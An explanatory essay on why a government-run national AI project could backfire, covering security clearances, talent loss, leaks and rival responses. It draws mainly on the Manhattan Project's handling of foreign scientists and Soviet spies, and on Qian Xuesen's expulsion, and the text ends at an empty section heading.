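# Why a government-run national AI project could backfire: secrecy, security clearances, talent loss and rival responses

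## What a government-run AI project would be and how it might backfire

In a national AI project, a government owns or directs the building of the most advanced AI, usually at one secured site or under one command. Americans tend to call the idea a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast such a project in a 2024 essay, and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one later that year. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison throughout government rhetoric and media coverage, and quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

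The proposals differ over what the project should build. In some, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. In others, it is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers use both terms loosely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* defines AGI much more strictly than most writers do, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, and treats superintelligence as what the same project would build next.

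For now, the most capable AI models come from private labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United States is not close to formally nationalising any of them, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review. President Trump named four officials in October 2026 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the body has no statutory authority.

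### The forms it could take

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the main ways a government could set up a national AI project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, so they present a US project as something to avoid. A government could nationalise a company, which would keep its staff, code and data centres under a new owner. It could found a state laboratory, which would start with none of these and have to hire researchers away from industry. It could also form a public-private partnership or absorb several labs into one body under state command. For scale, Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of US economic output in their peak years.

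Partnerships cover the widest range of arrangements. In a mild version, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes, labs would get access to the government's highly secure computing facilities and government cyber agencies would test the labs' defences with simulated attacks, but no one would change employer. At the other extreme, a partnership can closely resemble a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, might produce this result without any transfer of ownership. The act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials. If the government used those powers to claim the advanced chips, too few would remain for anyone else to train a frontier model, which would effectively ban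 competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that people dispute whether courts and Congress would tolerate this.

A project between these two ends may have no clear start date. *Soft Nationalization* describes a process in which the government gains control of the labs one policy lever at a time and keeps full nationalisation as a last resort. The Cairo Review describes a similar progression. First the state requires reporting and model evaluations so that it can see what the labs are doing. Then it makes some training runs and releases conditional on its permission. After that, it introduces classified development work and secure facilities inside companies that remain private. Some people would rather go straight to public ownership, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous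 technology.

The argument that a government-run project would backfire depends partly on the project's form, though ownership is probably the least important part of that form. A private company that required security clearances for its best team would face most of the personnel problems that critics predict, while a state-owned company that kept hiring foreigners and publishing papers would face few of them.

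### What supporters hope to gain

The case for a single project starts with competition with China. Pooling the computing power of all the American labs should speed up the work and lengthen the country's lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a large enough lead would also let the country slow down later, when its systems become dangerous. A single project would also have fewer systems to defend, and the government's own security services would help defend them. This matters a good deal if the labs cannot protect themselves, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes their security as far below what is needed to withstand a prioritised attack by a hostile state. Finally, domestic competitors would no longer race each other, which should give them time for safety work that they feel unable to do with a rival close behind.

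Forethought, a research organisation, examined these hopes and was doubtful. China might merge its own labs in response, bureaucracy might cancel out the gain from pooled chips, and a government that had sold the project to voters as a race against China would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would do net harm, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one body. That objection is serious but separate from backfiring, since it would apply even if the project met all its goals.

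### What there is to keep secret

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in very large files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, including what others have tried without success. Researchers carry much of this knowledge in their heads, so securing the servers is not enough to protect it.

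Governments protect such things mainly by deciding who may know them. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, investigators comb through criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and give some applicants a polygraph test, a process that can take months or even years. Compartmentalisation then limits what cleared people learn by giving each worker only the information their task requires, so that one spy or careless employee can expose only part of the secret. The most sensitive US sites also restrict access physically, with guarded buildings, computers cut off from outside networks and a ban on phones.

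Sella Nevo, lead author of a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need cover only small groups, because most work in a lab does not require direct access to the weights of the full frontier model. This argument is good for weights but weaker for algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can know in full without ever having had permission to copy a file. A government that wanted to guard its methods would therefore have to apply the rules to many more people. Much of the disagreement about how many researchers a project would lose comes from different assumptions about whether it would guard only the weights or the methods as well.

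### Four objections

**Clearance rules shrink the pool of researchers.** The state classifies the work, so everyone on the project needs a clearance. The check is slow, and the job may involve a remote site and constant monitoring. People with other offers take them, and the project advances more slowly than the companies did. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup instead if the government sent them to rural North Dakota. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised Chinese lab could likewise fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state computing power.

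This chain holds only if reluctant engineers have somewhere else to go. If the government had taken the chips, there might be no American startup at the frontier, and those engineers would have to accept the conditions, change field or leave the country. The chain also holds only if human researchers remain the bottleneck. Barnett and Scher expect that a national project might run AI systems as automated researchers, in which case a small cleared staff with many chips could matter more than the hundreds who stayed away. But someone would still have to judge whether the automated work was safe, and a shortage of good people would harm that judgment first.

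**People with foreign ties are excluded and may work for rivals.** Non-citizens do not qualify for a US security clearance, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The one exception, a limited access authorization, goes no higher than the Secret level, covers a single project and lapses when that project ends. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes that a large fraction of the top researchers on a US project would have to be Chinese nationals. If both are right, the rules would exclude many of the people the project needs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that shutting out foreign researchers would push the best in the field towards foreign competitors, and China actively recruits such people.

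Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The figure shows how much the field depends on immigration, but the share whom clearance rules would bar outright must be smaller. Many of those researchers may now be US citizens, and citizens who were born abroad or have family there can apply for a clearance, though their foreign ties may count against them. Unlike the critics, *America's Superintelligence Project* describes the Chinese nationals in American labs as a security risk, because Chinese intelligence is known to press people through family and financial connections. Just Security proposes a compromise that matches vetting to access, with simple screening for most staff and a thorough investigation of the few who could move raw weights.

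**Rivals treat the project as a threat and respond.** If the United States announces a project, or China detects one, Chinese leaders might conclude that its purpose is a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer defend themselves or deter attack. They might then speed up their own programme, or try to steal from the American one or sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that satellites would easily spot a desert compound full of chips, and that China would not wait to see what the compound produced before responding. Forethought adds that China might blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

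Scholars of international relations would call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. In the textbook version, the others' fear rests partly on misreading the first state's intentions. A project that openly sought dominance would be worse, because the rival would be reading those intentions correctly. Critics find it harder to establish how much of the rival's response a formal project would cause. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already take the dealings between Anthropic and the US security agencies as proof that Washington puts national security above a private lab's values, so some of the reaction may come even without government ownership.

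**Secrecy would drive away researchers and slow the work, and a determined state would still get the secrets.** *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Ord reasons that an AI project with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, would lose its key ideas at a similar rate. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little of the time for safety work that supporters count on.

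A government project that leaked secrets might still be worth something if it leaked half as much as the private labs, whose security is not considered airtight. It also matters who gets the secrets. Forethought thinks centralising would probably do more to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill to steal from a harder target and a stronger reason to try.

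### Where the objections pull against each other

A critic cannot simply add these harms together. If China can read the project's secrets more or less as they appear, it has less to fear from the project, because it will not fall far behind. If the project hides its work well, the complaint about leaks no longer applies, but Chinese planners have to guess at what it is doing and may well assume the worst. Barnett and Scher discuss a related problem in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They write that this standoff largely requires projects secure enough to keep model weights from terrorists, but not secure enough to stop rival governments from seeing each other's progress and interfering with it.

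The personnel objections create a similar tension. A project that drove away its best people would be slower, and so less likely to achieve world domination. Excluding foreign nationals is also meant to reduce leaks, so anyone who wants them admitted has to accept some added risk of espionage or argue that vetting can keep that risk low.

The four harms could still occur together, but only if a rival's intelligence services were good at stealing technology and bad at judging progress. Rivals respond to what they believe about a project, and they can see from a large guarded site that something important is under way, but not how well it is going. A government could therefore alarm China with an understaffed project while Chinese spies stole its methods without learning enough about its prospects to be reassured.

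### What a historical case can show

Much of the evidence on these points comes from older programmes, especially nuclear ones. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. She argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't alike, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows what has failed before. But the limits she collects are severe. There was only one Manhattan Project, and nobody can rerun it without the secrecy to see whether open work would have gone faster. The historical record may also be biased. People remember the expelled scientist who went on to build a rival's missiles and forget those who took quiet teaching jobs, so a famous case can prove that a chain of events is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens.

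The differences between nuclear weapons and AI suggest that the nuclear precedent understates the risks of talent loss and theft. Private industry leads in AI, as it did not in the early nuclear age, and today's engineers have well-paid alternatives to government service, so more of them would probably refuse to work at a secluded site than wartime experience suggests. Stolen model weights would also help a rival sooner than a stolen bomb design did. A government with a bomb design still had to make plutonium or enrich uranium, which took a long time, but weights are the finished product, and a thief with enough chips could use them at once.

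## The Manhattan Project: foreign-born scientists, secrecy and Soviet spies

The US Army took over the American atomic bomb programme in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. Less than three years later, in July 1945, the project tested a working bomb in the New Mexico desert. Supporters of a national AI project take this as proof that a government can gather a field's best people at guarded sites and beat its rivals. Critics point out that the Soviet Union had a description of the bomb before the test. How the army chose and treated its scientists gets less attention, and it complicates both arguments. Groves depended on foreigners and on people whom security officers distrusted, and most of the spies he failed to stop were native-born Americans.

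### Refugees and allies

Refugees from fascism got the project started. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. Six years later he borrowed money to test the idea with uranium at Columbia University. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium. Szilard attended its first meeting with two other Hungarians, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. Another Department of Energy history says the three felt it was their job to warn the Americans and took Roosevelt's slowness to mean he had not grasped the threat.

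Enrico Fermi, an Italian, led the team that started the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Hans Bethe, from Germany, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, in New Mexico. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany working in Britain, made a bomb look practical when they calculated in 1940 that it would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. Frisch had time for the problem partly because British rules barred him, as an enemy alien, from the secret radar work at his university. A committee of British physicists confirmed the result in the MAUD Report of July 1941, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, briefed Roosevelt on it that October. From late 1943, Britain also sent scientists to work on the project. About two dozen members of this British Mission, including Frisch and Peierls, went to Los Alamos.

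Some of these people were foreign-born citizens and others were foreign nationals, a difference that matters a great deal under clearance rules. Bethe and Teller became US citizens in 1941, Szilard in March 1943 and Fermi in July 1944. Szilard and Fermi, who had done the most to invent the Chicago reactor, were therefore still foreign nationals when it first ran. The members of the British Mission were foreign nationals throughout the war. Today's citizenship rule for clearances would have kept all of these foreign nationals out of the work they did.

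### The people the army distrusted

The army worried about loyalty, but it was always short of trained scientists. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes a policy of weighing the risk each doubtful person posed against what that person could contribute. Groves later explained that finishing the bomb had to come before everything else, including clearing personnel.

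J. Robert Oppenheimer was the hardest test of this policy. He was a native New Yorker, and the objection to him was political. He had given money to Communist-backed causes until the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been Communists. Groves still chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, when he had only an interim clearance. That June Boris Pash, an army counterintelligence officer investigating Soviet spying at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Pash suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy who could take over, or summon him to Washington for a stern warning and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash recommended the third option. Groves made a quick visit to Los Alamos and in July ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared regardless of what the files contained, because he was "absolutely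 essential to the project".

Groves admitted four years later that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared Oppenheimer. He could do it because he answered for the bomb as well as for its secrets, and so had a reason to trade one against the other. A national AI project that copied his fences but left clearances to a separate security agency would have nobody in that position. (The Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the work after the war, took Oppenheimer's clearance away in 1954.)

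Groves trusted Szilard much less. Szilard told colleagues openly that the army would misuse the bomb, and he took his complaints to Groves's superiors. In October 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, tried to move Szilard out, and Groves feared that an angry Szilard would leave with everything he knew. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces a letter that Groves drafted on 28 October for the Secretary of War to sign. It was a request for the Attorney General to intern Szilard until the war ended as an enemy alien, which he was because he was a Hungarian citizen. Compton and Szilard settled their quarrel, Compton sent a hasty telegram, and the letter never went out.

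Szilard spent the rest of the war under surveillance. When security officials proposed in June 1943 to end it, Groves refused, arguing that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on something vital. The agents never found much. Two years later Groves was still looking for evidence, and *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces his request to Lord Cherwell for help. Cherwell was the British minister whose Oxford laboratory had once employed Szilard.

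Groves wrote in 1945 that he had kept Szilard on purely for security. Gene Dannen, who runs an archive of Szilard documents, disputes this in a comment on Wellerstein's essay. He says Groves was prepared to force Szilard out unless he signed over his patents, and Szilard stayed because leaving would have felt like desertion. Whatever Groves's motive, there was a serious case for keeping doubtful people inside, which Bush had made in a February 1942 letter that Wellerstein quotes. Bush was defending Compton, whom the Navy had refused to clear because he had signed too many petitions. Bush reasoned that a physicist who already understood fission might learn nothing new by joining, and once inside he would be under oath and under control. If a bomb came close, Bush thought, it might be wise to bring in nearly every American physicist who knew the subject.

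Bush's argument seems to apply rather well to AI, since AI researchers who leave a project also take their knowledge with them. The United States later did the reverse when it forced out the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who went on to build missiles for China. But a project can keep scientists without making much use of them. The Manhattan Project paid Szilard but got little from him after 1942, and according to the Department of Energy, he had become something of a pariah, outside the main work.

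### Compartmentalisation and what it cost

Groves called compartmentalisation the heart of security, and he applied it to groups as well as individuals. Managers organised staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Civilian administrators had compartmentalised research before the army arrived, and the army extended the practice to almost everything. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no single person could see what a plant was for, had equipment built in one place and assembled in another, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

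Scientists at different laboratories could not talk freely to each other either. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew up an agreement that listed the information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange and named the people who could exchange it. It ruled out information about production reactors, weapons and the timetable. On the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader from Los Alamos had to travel to Chicago.

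Compartmentalisation also kept most of Congress from knowing about the project. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, briefed the leaders of the House in February 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year and officials could no longer hide the money in the army's general budget. Most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Groves had reason to want the project hidden from its overseers as well as from its enemies.

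Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer argued that people designing a weapon nobody had built before could not know in advance whose knowledge they would need, and he held a regular colloquium where qualified scientific staff could hear about problems across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but could tolerate it because the site stood on a remote mesa behind a fence and censors read the mail. Scientists at Los Alamos could share more with each other but were more isolated from the outside world, and people imagine a similar arrangement when they picture AI researchers at a desert compound.

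Even that was too much for Edward Condon, a prominent physicist who left Los Alamos after about a month and returned to industry. He wrote that the security policy depressed him and meant doing a very hard job with three hands tied. Others stayed and complained. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of the restrictions, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos was too restrictive. Secrecy could endanger people as well as slow the work. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that staff at the Tennessee plants were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. He went there to explain the physics so that they could handle the uranium safely.

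Szilard told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartmentalisation had not stopped scientists from putting together the facts which showed that enough uranium-235, the fissile form of the metal, could be produced. The MAUD Report had made that point to American scientists by the summer of 1941, so the failure he described must have happened earlier, under civilian rules and more than a year before Groves took command. It is therefore not evidence against Groves, though people often quote it that way. Szilard was also a party to the dispute, and no one can check his estimate. James Franck, a German-born physicist in Chicago, is probably more reliable because he acknowledged points on both sides. In September 1945 he conceded that the army had needed to be unrelenting, but said that this had wasted talent and lost time.

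Groves thought compartmentalisation had done no such harm and had made people more productive, because it made them "stick to their knitting". That may well have been true of a plant operator watching a dial, but it is harder to believe of the people working out why a bomb design would fail.

### The spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had taken refuge in Britain, did the most damage. He was already passing British bomb research to Soviet intelligence when he became a British subject in 1942. He came to the United States with the British Mission at the end of 1943 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. Britain had vouched for its scientists, and Groves had accepted its word.

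Fuchs supplied information about methods of enriching uranium, but his information about plutonium mattered more. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of fissile metal into another. In reactor-made plutonium, so many atoms split without a trigger (spontaneous fission) that such a bomb would blow itself apart too early. Scientists at Los Alamos discovered this in 1944 and turned to implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the spontaneous fission problem was entirely new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium samples to measure. In June 1945 Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the implosion bomb. He confessed to British investigators in January 1950.

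Theodore Hall, an American, was the youngest physicist on the project at 19. In late 1944 he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York, saying that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. Moscow got the implosion design from him as well, along with material on uranium enrichment. US codebreakers identified him after the war from Soviet cables. Hall did not confess, and the government was unwilling to reveal in court that it had been reading Soviet messages, so he went free.

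David Greenglass, another American, was an army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos. He passed on rough sketches of the moulds for the implosion explosives in 1945, and a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, had recruited him. Greenglass later testified against Rosenberg and his own sister, Ethel, and the government executed them both.

George Koval came from Sioux City, Iowa, according to a book review published by the CIA (2021). His parents were Jewish immigrants from Russia who had welcomed the revolution. According to Kirkus Reviews, the family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932, and Koval studied chemistry in Moscow until Soviet military intelligence recruited him and sent him back to America. The US Army drafted him in 1943 and, unaware of this history, assigned him to the bomb project. He worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and from 1945 at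 Dayton, Ohio, where the project prepared polonium for the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. He told Moscow about the work at both sites. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes the historian Robert Norris, who calls the posting a "lucky hit" because no intelligence service could have arranged for the army to send him there. Koval's biographer, Ann Hagedorn, says in The Times of Israel's *'He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance'* that he escaped notice partly because the project needed his skills and partly because a man from the Midwest fitted in. Few people in the West had heard of him until Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal in 2007, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

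Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identify a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, who was also an American. They note that until 1995 the public knew only of Fuchs and Greenglass. The list of known spies has grown for decades and may still be incomplete.

During the war, army agents identified employees of the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information through the Communist Party to the Soviet consulate, and the laboratory dismissed them. In Chicago, the FBI traced a Soviet agent to several contacts inside Compton's laboratory. One of these contacts seems to have been the chemist Clarence Hiskey, the subject of The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023). The army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him far from any secrets. Secrecy made it harder to punish espionage, because officials didn't arrest him for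 fear that a trial would reveal the project.

The successes made project staff confident. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a 1944 page of the project's internal history in which staff expressed the belief that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. Fuchs, Hall and Koval were all working on the project by the end of that year. The army learned of the spying at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended. A government running a secret AI project should probably give little weight to its own belief that nothing has leaked.

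### Whether nationality predicted spying

Three of the four known Los Alamos spies were native-born Americans, as was Koval. A ban on foreign nationals would have stopped only Fuchs. Moscow would still have received the implosion design from Hall, though in less detail and without a second source to confirm it was genuine. The ban would also have excluded Fermi, Szilard and the whole British Mission.

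On a crude count, a foreigner at Los Alamos was much more likely to be a spy than an American was. Britain sent about two dozen scientists there and one of them was a spy, whereas the three American spies came from a workforce of a couple of thousand. One case is far too few to support a rate, and the gap would narrow if the comparison covered only scientists with wide access. The record shows that a nationality rule would have missed most of the spies and kept out scientists the project needed, but it does not show that foreigners and citizens posed equal risks.

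Communist sympathy linked the spies much better than citizenship did. But if the army had rejected everyone with Communist friends, it would have lost Oppenheimer and might still have admitted Koval, who kept quiet about his years in Moscow. Better checks on individuals could have caught Koval and perhaps Fuchs, who had been a party activist in Germany, but they would have taken time, and Groves was in a hurry. The Soviet Union also had an unusual advantage in the 1940s because educated people all over the world believed in its cause. A state that recruits mainly through patriotism or pressure on relatives will find more of its spies among its own nationals, so foreign ties could predict spying better in a contest with China than they did in 1944.

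Compartmentalisation limited Greenglass, who saw only the parts that came through his workshop. It could do little to limit Fuchs, who needed the information he stole for his own work on the theory of implosion. The colloquia may have let Fuchs and Hall learn more, but closing them would not have kept implosion secret from Fuchs.

### The papers that stopped appearing

Szilard, whom Groves considered a security risk, was among the first to ask for secrecy. In 1939 he urged fellow physicists to stop publishing on fission, but the French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and the effort largely collapsed. In 1940 a committee of the US National Research Council persuaded most American scientists to hold back sensitive papers. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that work on atomic topics had vanished from the journals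 by the end of that year.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, one of the two discoverers of spontaneous fission, noticed that the Americans had published nothing new on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that they had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to demand a Soviet one. Peierls, who had made the Birmingham calculation with Frisch, tells this story in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, and he doubts that anyone can say whether the letter made a difference by itself. Stalin had better information by then, because Soviet intelligence had obtained the MAUD Report, almost certainly from the British official John Cairncross, and had picked up signs of a German project. On 28 September 1942, Stalin ordered work to resume.

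So the silence did alert Flyorov, but only to something Soviet spies had already reported. Open publication could also help a rival. Before the war reached them, two other Soviet physicists, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had used a paper that Peierls published openly to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Flyorov could infer from the gap in the journals that Americans were at work, but he could not learn the physics from it.

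The army faced the same difficulty at home. In June 1943 the government asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had resisted the plan because he feared it would do more harm than good. The censors advised him to let local newspapers print some harmless news about the plants in Washington state and Tennessee, since a total blackout of such enormous building sites would draw more attention.

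### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet programme was slow to use what its spies collected. The MAUD Report reached Moscow in October 1941 and went unused for about a year. German armies were closing in on the city, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the documents were a trap. In 1944, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the new project, had a laboratory of about 100 people, including support staff. That September, after studying some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, he wrote to Beria that Soviet work was still "completely unsatisfactory".

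Stalin had known about the American project for years, but the Soviet effort stayed modest while the country was fighting for survival. The bombing of Hiroshima moved him to spend without limit. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed a decree that made the bomb a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, but he told the Nuclear Museum that some of the later hostility between the two countries might have been avoided if President Truman had told Stalin plainly about the weapon beforehand.

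A shortage of uranium was a bigger obstacle to the Soviet bomb than a lack of knowledge. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium, and Groves had tried to deny it to them by securing most of the known world supply for the West. Soviet searchers found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on his first experimental reactor. Large uranium deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946.

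The Soviets also had help from a public source, the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked that the US government released days after Hiroshima. Groves supported the release because it made clear what former employees could and could not discuss, and because he thought the real secrets were technical details that the report left out. His critics thought a rival would gain most from the general outline. The historian Michael Gordin sides mainly with the critics, because Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of newcomers to the field.

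Kurchatov decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because it was the quickest safe choice. His staff still had to check everything because Fuchs's description might be unreliable, and he could not tell most of them where his ideas came from. The first plutonium production reactor started in June 1948 and then had to shut down for repairs. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on 29 August 1949, about two years later than Kurchatov had originally planned. The test still shocked Washington.

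Historians disagree about how much of this time the spies saved:

| Source | Estimated effect of espionage |
|---|---|
| Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb* | Two to three years; without it, a bomb in 1951 or 1952 |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | About one year |
| Gordin | Perhaps no time at all, but a great deal of uncertainty |

Kovalchuk and colleagues work at the institute that bears Kurchatov's name, and may be inclined to credit its scientists over the spies. Gordin argues that checking the stolen material took so long that the work might have gone as fast without it. This is hard to accept for plutonium. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists would have discovered the spontaneous fission problem only when a reactor had produced enough plutonium to measure, in 1947 at the earliest. They would then have had to develop implosion from scratch, which took Los Alamos about a year with far greater resources.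 The spying therefore seems likely to have saved a year or two, and Holloway's higher figure is quite possible. Even a short delay might have mattered, because some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin bolder when he approved the invasion of South Korea in 1950.

### What supporters can fairly claim

The project's defenders can say that it worked. It brought foreigners and political suspects into a secret programme and kept nearly all of them there until the job was done. It also hid the bomb from the countries it was meant to be used against. The National Counterintelligence Center reports no confirmed Axis espionage against the project and no proven enemy sabotage. Japan had no warning of the weapon. Germany never learned the MAUD Report's central finding. On the night of Hiroshima, its leading physicists, interned in an English country house, did not believe the news at first.

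Secrecy was only part of the reason Germany did not build a bomb, since it had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full bomb programme. The United States kept its monopoly for four years even though the Soviet Union had the plans. This strongly supports the defenders' case, because it shows that a project can leak badly and still hold a useful lead. But Washington could not plan around that lead because it did not know how long it would last. Holloway (1996) notes in *Physics Today* that American officials had very little information about Soviet progress in the late 1940s, and that their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb differed widely.

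### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The Soviet Union needed four years mostly because it had to develop mines and build reactors and factories, which spies could not supply. Fuchs and the others delivered roughly 10,000 pages, but turning them into a bomb still took hundreds of thousands of people. Stolen model weights would need no such industry. Checking the stolen information slowed Kurchatov's team, but a thief could check model weights in an afternoon by running the model. Computing power is still scarce, so the closest equivalent to Groves's control of uranium would be control of advanced chips, though a rival that already has enough chips would not need four years.

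Algorithmic secrets are closer to what Fuchs stole. They may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and they help only a recipient with the skill to apply them. The Soviet Union's excellent physicists had that skill, and so do China's excellent AI researchers.

The army also had advantages in keeping its scientists that no AI project could count on. In 1942 there was no fission industry for Condon's colleagues to join, most of them wanted to defeat Hitler, and the government could draft or even intern those who were reluctant. AI engineers who disliked the security rules could return to companies that sell their work to the public, and rivals can study those products without recruiting spies.

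## Qian Xuesen and the China Initiative: where scientists under suspicion went

During the war the US Army mostly kept the scientists it distrusted. Five years later it turned against Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Qian was a single, exceptional case, though critics of security restrictions often cite him as proof that excluding scientists strengthens a country's rivals. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, made scientists of Chinese origin across the United States feel under suspicion, and social scientists could count how many of them left.

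### Qian's rise and expulsion

Qian came from Shanghai to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a scholarship in 1935. A year later he moved to Caltech, where he joined a group that people called the Suicide Squad because its rocket experiments were so dangerous. In 1943 he and two others from the group drafted the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for the Caltech lab that built rockets for the army and later joined NASA. The army gave him a security clearance although he was a foreign national. In 1945 it sent him to Germany with the temporary rank of colonel to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He became a permanent US resident in 1947, and in 1949 Caltech made him the first director of its jet propulsion centre.

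Army intelligence had known since the early 1940s of allegations that Qian was a Communist, but had let him work. On 6 June 1950, less than three weeks before the Korean War began, the army revoked his security clearance. The suspicion had some basis, since Qian had attended meetings of a Communist Party unit in Pasadena, but nobody produced evidence that he had spied.

Two weeks later Qian announced he would resign, and that summer he packed for China. He apparently meant to settle family matters and come back. Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the navy, knew him and wanted to keep him in the country. Then a packing company told customs officers that some of Qian's papers carried secret markings. Immigration officers arrested him and held him for two weeks. The officials who went through the papers found nothing classified.

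In April 1951 the immigration service declared Qian subject to deportation but forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission. Officials hoped to keep him in the country until his knowledge was out of date. He taught at Caltech under surveillance, did no classified work and wrote a well-regarded textbook on control systems. The government let him go in August 1955, reportedly in exchange for American airmen whom China had captured during the Korean War, and he reached China that October.

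In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the Chinese defence ministry's new missile institute. He led the development of the Dongfeng ballistic missiles, one of which carried a live nuclear warhead in a 1966 test. The Long March space rockets grew out of the same work, and China launched its first satellite in 1970. Kimball later called the US treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

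### Whether China needed him

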